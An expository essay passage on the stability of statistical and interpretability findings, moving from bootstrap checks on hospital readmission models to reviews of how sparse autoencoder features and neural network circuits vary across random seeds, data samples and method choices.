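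Suppose a hospital wants to know which factors predict readmission. Its analysts try a small tree, a lasso equation and a random forest. Some patients have no kidney test on record, so the analysts prepare one version of the data without these patients and another with typical values filled in. They require an AUC of at least 0.70 on held-out patients, and the lasso equation fails with 0.64. They then fit the other two models to 100 bootstrap samples of each version, 400 fits in all, and count how often each factor ranks among the top three. The results might look like this:

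| Factor | Tree, patients left out | Tree, values filled in | Forest, patients left out | Forest, values filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 97% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Kidney test | 91% | 34% | 94% | 41% |
| Age | 48% | 52% | 88% | 90% |

Only the finding about earlier admissions holds under every change. The importance of the kidney test depends on how the analysts treated missing values, and the importance of age depends on the kind of model. An analyst who resampled only the first version of the data would have thought the finding about the kidney test almost as reliable as the one about earlier admissions.

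The second step matters because a bad model can disagree with the others simply by being bad. Like the margin ε in a Rashomon set, this step requires deciding how good a model must be to keep. Yu and Kumbier suggest using a standard already accepted in the field, keeping a fixed number of the best models, or keeping those whose accuracy is close to the best.

Yu and Kumbier acknowledge that the choice of perturbations is subjective. Someone who wants a stable result can try only mild changes, such as deleting one case at a time. They therefore say analysts should publish their code and a written justification for each choice. The choices remain subjective, but other researchers can see them and object. An analyst who finds an unstable result may also be tempted to keep changing the question until something looks stable. Yu and Kumbier recommend checking any such new finding on data not used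 in the search.

VeridicalFlow, a Python package from 2022 that Yu helped develop, makes parts of this workflow easier to carry out. Donnelly and colleagues cite it and treat stability in Yu and Kumbier's sense as a requirement for RID. RID screens models by loss, then varies both the model and the sample, but not the data cleaning or the kind of model. An analyst who wants to test those choices has to repeat the whole calculation for each alternative. With 100 variables, this could add weeks of computing on a single machine, whereas refitting one small tree under each alternative would usually take seconds.

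## Are readable accounts of neural networks unstable too?

A neural network contains millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can read it the way a doctor reads a small decision tree. Researchers try to extract a readable structure from it, such as a list of the concepts it represents or a diagram of the parts that perform a task. These structures are often unstable too. Refitting a tree replaces the model that makes the predictions, whereas repeating an extraction can change the explanation but leaves the network unchanged.

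An extracted structure can change with the random seed, a number that fixes the extraction method's random choices, or with the texts or images that researchers run through the network. Researchers can measure the first effect by rerunning the method with a new seed and the second by using new data, much as they use bootstrap samples to measure how much a model depends on which patients were included.

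### A dictionary of features

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produces 768 of them per layer. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because it may respond to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the activations as the sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, which for GPT-2 is a fixed list of 768 numbers. The autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions. Training brings this sum close to the original activations while keeping most features inactive. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and describe what the texts have in common, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

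Autoencoders limit the number of active features in different ways. The TopK version keeps only the k strongest features, for example 64 out of 16,384. An older version uses ReLU with an L1 penalty on the total strength of the active features, much as the lasso penalises coefficients.

### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. To compare two autoencoders, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder's weights and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each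 time.

By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some features without a partner were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well where the feature would be active. A researcher with only the other dictionary would not have found it.

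Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. They compared only the decoder's directions, which is a looser test. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of them, and a tenth in at most 5 per cent. Longer training helped at first, but after ten billion tokens (words and word pieces), about 8 per cent of the features still almost never reappeared.

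How many features recur across dictionaries depends heavily on k, the number of active features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three dictionaries of 8,192 features on Pythia 70M for each of three values of k. With k = 64, 64 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a match in both of the others, and with k = 128, 56 per cent did. With k = 256, only 3 per cent did. Most features in that case were never active, but even among the others only about 16 per cent had matches. Lim and colleagues warn that feeding every run the same data in the same order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so tests that change only the random seed may overstate how well features recur.

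Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run, although one might expect the most important features to recur most often. They measured a feature's importance by how much the language model's predictions worsened when they removed the feature from the reconstruction. Their seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training batches, so this result mixes the effect of the starting weights with a small effect of the data.

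They trace the problem to a few extremely large activations, which make most of the variation lie along a single direction. Suppose an activation is just two numbers, (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) reproduces it with a strength of 10. Two features pointing along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) also reproduce it, each with a strength of about 8.3, because their second numbers cancel. Countless other pairs work too, and nothing in TopK favors one pair over another, so each seed may produce a different pair. Removing either feature leaves the other's second number uncancelled, which does a lot of damage and makes the removed feature look important.

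This is compatible with the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that stable features as a group contribute more to the network's predictions than unstable ones. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive link between importance and recurrence across the whole dictionary. The reversal mainly affects the top of the list, where researchers usually look.

### Changing the data

Fewer studies have varied the data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small random samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For Google's Gemma 2 2B and an autoencoder related to TopK, 2 per cent of the features matched the large run's when the small run used 5 million activations, 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. With a ReLU autoencoder, the figures were 28, 41 and 47 per cent. Both runs seem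 to have started from the same weights, because two of the three example pairs in the paper occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be very unlikely. The differences therefore seem to come from the data.

Cutting the data by nine-tenths is much more drastic than deleting a few cases, so these figures do not show how a dictionary responds to a small change. However, they show that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the features will recur. Dictionaries trained on 25 or 50 million activations preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the large one, although most of their features had no match in it.

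In *Archetypal SAE*, a study of networks that process images, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to those used on trees. When they changed only the random seed, matched features in TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of about 0.5. They report a similar trend when perturbing 5 or 10 per cent of the data. They take 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts survive and half are new, but the average would be the same if every feature had shifted partway.

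The data can also leave a choice open, as surrogate variables do for a tree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

The table keeps the causes apart. The rules for a match differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

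| Study | What changed | Network | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Starting weights | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Starting weights | Pythia 160M | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Starting weights | GPT-2 | Decoder match, averaged over 95 other runs | 75% |
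| Lim and colleagues (k = 64) | Starting weights | Pythia 70M | Decoder match in both other runs | 64% |
| Delisle and Tan | Starting weights and batch order | Five networks | Decoder match in one other run | 47–63% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million activations instead of 500 million | Gemma 2 2B | Encoder and decoder match in the large run | 29–47% |

### More consistent dictionaries

The simplest remedy is to choose a different kind of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2, each with about the same number of active features. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several values of k.

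| Autoencoder | Variance explained | In at least 95% of runs | In at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

The L1 penalty gives the most consistent dictionary but the worst reconstruction. The two-number example suggests why it makes dictionaries more consistent. The single feature has a total strength of 10 and the pair 16.7, so penalising total strength favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, and reconstruction hardly changed.

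Delisle and Tan's main remedy removes the dominant direction from the activations before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected networks, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. But only 44–68 per cent of features recurred across whole dictionaries, so the method stabilises the top-ranked features but leaves most of the instability in place.

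Fel and colleagues require each feature to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one in a relaxed version, so a feature cannot point in a direction far from all the data. They report that the features are much more stable across runs, and that the relaxed version reconstructs activations as well as ordinary autoencoders do. This restriction is a stronger bias in Turney's sense, so the greater stability alone does not show that the network uses these features.

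Another option is to pool many runs, as stability selection does for variables. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This method requires training several dictionaries to get one. The further training also made some features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

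Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about TopK in *Position*. They argue that researchers should treat consistency as an essential test of a dictionary, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK on a language model's activations. This score is the average similarity of matched features, so it is not comparable with the 30 per cent reported by Paulo and Belrose. An average of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a similarity of 0.80, or that 60 per cent are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.50. With a threshold of 0.7, all the features would count as shared in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

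Song and colleagues also prove that two TopK dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if the data is varied enough, each activation is an exact sum of k features, and the reconstruction is perfect. In artificial data with 16 true features, TopK recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. On real networks, however, both Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found that ReLU was more consistent than TopK. The artificial test used the right dictionary size and the right k, which nobody knows for a real network.

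### Circuits

A dictionary lists what a network represents but does not show how the network uses it. To find that out, researchers treat the network as a diagram of connected components and look for a circuit, a small part said to perform a particular task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that circuits are meant to capture how components in different layers work together to produce a behaviour.

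Suppose the task is to complete "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. A researcher runs the network on this prompt and on a second one with a different starting year. The researcher then replaces the activity on one connection in the first run with its activity from the second and records how much the answer changes. Averaging these changes over many prompts gives each connection a score, and the connections with the highest scores form the circuit. As with subset selection, a small change in a score can move a connection into or out of the circuit.

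Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, kept the network fixed and drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They did this for three simple language tasks on GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

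Part of the variation comes from the network, because a connection can matter for one prompt and not for another. In GPT-2, a typical connection's exact score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Exact scores take a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate them. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean with the approximation that Méloux and colleagues examined.

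Circuits from new sets of prompts had an average Jaccard index of 0.79, and those from paraphrased prompts 0.80, both higher than for circuits from bootstrap samples. This is surprising, since a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new set. The averages are not fully comparable, because one of the three tasks had no paraphrases. The bootstrap circuits were also poor explanations because, on average, they gave a different answer from the whole network on 44 per cent of prompts.

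Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the effect of switching between batches of similar prompts from the effect of rephrasing them. Their scoring method substantially reduces the variation between batches, so the variation it removes was estimation error. They also find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. A better estimate would not remove this second kind of variation, because the researcher has asked about a different part of the network's behaviour.

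A stable circuit can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of a task, but also across different tasks, because they contained mostly the same blocks of the network. These circuits resemble Turney's procedure that always returns the same answer. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

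Méloux and colleagues point out that instability under resampling does not prove that several circuits are equally good, since the scores may be noisy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) had already settled this question for networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit in it without changing the seed or resampling the data.

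They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 possible readings, or about 45,500 in all. A reading assigns every neuron a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". They counted circuits that differ in a single connection as different, so the total exaggerates the variety. But in a larger experiment, none of the networks they trained had only one reading.

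The median number of readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models perform many tasks, so the problem could be milder in them, but nobody can list all their circuits to check.

### Different descriptions of the same network?

Two explanations can differ without either being wrong, just as a surveyor can locate every tree in a field using axes that run north and east or axes that follow the fences. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports that dictionaries for networks that solve physics equations had an average similarity of only about 0.35 across autoencoder seeds, and interprets them as different but equally valid descriptions. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather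 than a complete list of the features the network uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reply. Their unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered mostly the same region of activation space in every run. In an artificial test, they created 80 features that could point in any direction and 20 that all lay in one plane. Different runs consistently found the 80 but found the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were harder to recover because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

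However, the regions in GPT-2 are much larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable features spread over about 60 per cent of the available dimensions. Even a random direction would have about 60 per cent of its squared length inside a region of that size, so some of the agreement between runs would be expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

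To show that two dictionaries are equally valid, researchers would have to translate one into the other and check that both make the same correct predictions about the network. Suppose one auditor's dictionary has a feature for bank passwords and another's does not. If three features in the second dictionary are together active on the same texts, and switching them off changes the network's answers in the same way as switching off the password feature, the two dictionaries describe the same thing differently. If no combination of features does this, the second auditor has missed something.

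Some studies have carried out parts of this test. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were active on nearly the same words, with a median correlation of 0.90, but did not test the effect of changing them. Delisle and Tan tested this by altering five features, chosen from the 50 most important, to try to make three networks switch between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked. After they excluded features that helped to reconstruct the dominant direction, it worked 9 per cent of the time in GPT-2, 32 per cent in Pythia 1.4B and 4 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Success rates for matched features from other seeds were within half a percentage point of these.

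The excluded features came from the same dictionaries and helped to reconstruct the activations accurately, but they were useless for this purpose. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to make a description valid. A sensible description of each feature is not enough either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and many features still received descriptions that scored well. These dictionaries differed from those of a trained model in that few of their features recurred.

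Even dictionaries that pass such tests may differ in how finely they divide the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features in a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, unless researchers find another way to identify basic units.

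Experiments on a network cannot always rule out all but one explanation. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms by setting the values of intermediate steps and checking whether the output changed as it would under each algorithm. Both passed every test, and there were 159 ways of locating them in the network. An engineer who only wants to control the output could use either algorithm, but someone who wants to know which one the network runs would need a stricter definition of running an algorithm.

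Researchers who study networks have an advantage over Breiman's judges, who could not rerun the Colorado courts to see whether District N was slow. The researchers can give the same network new inputs, switch off any part of it and repeat the experiment as often as their resources allow. They can therefore still use an unstable dictionary or circuit to form hypotheses, then test them on the network itself.
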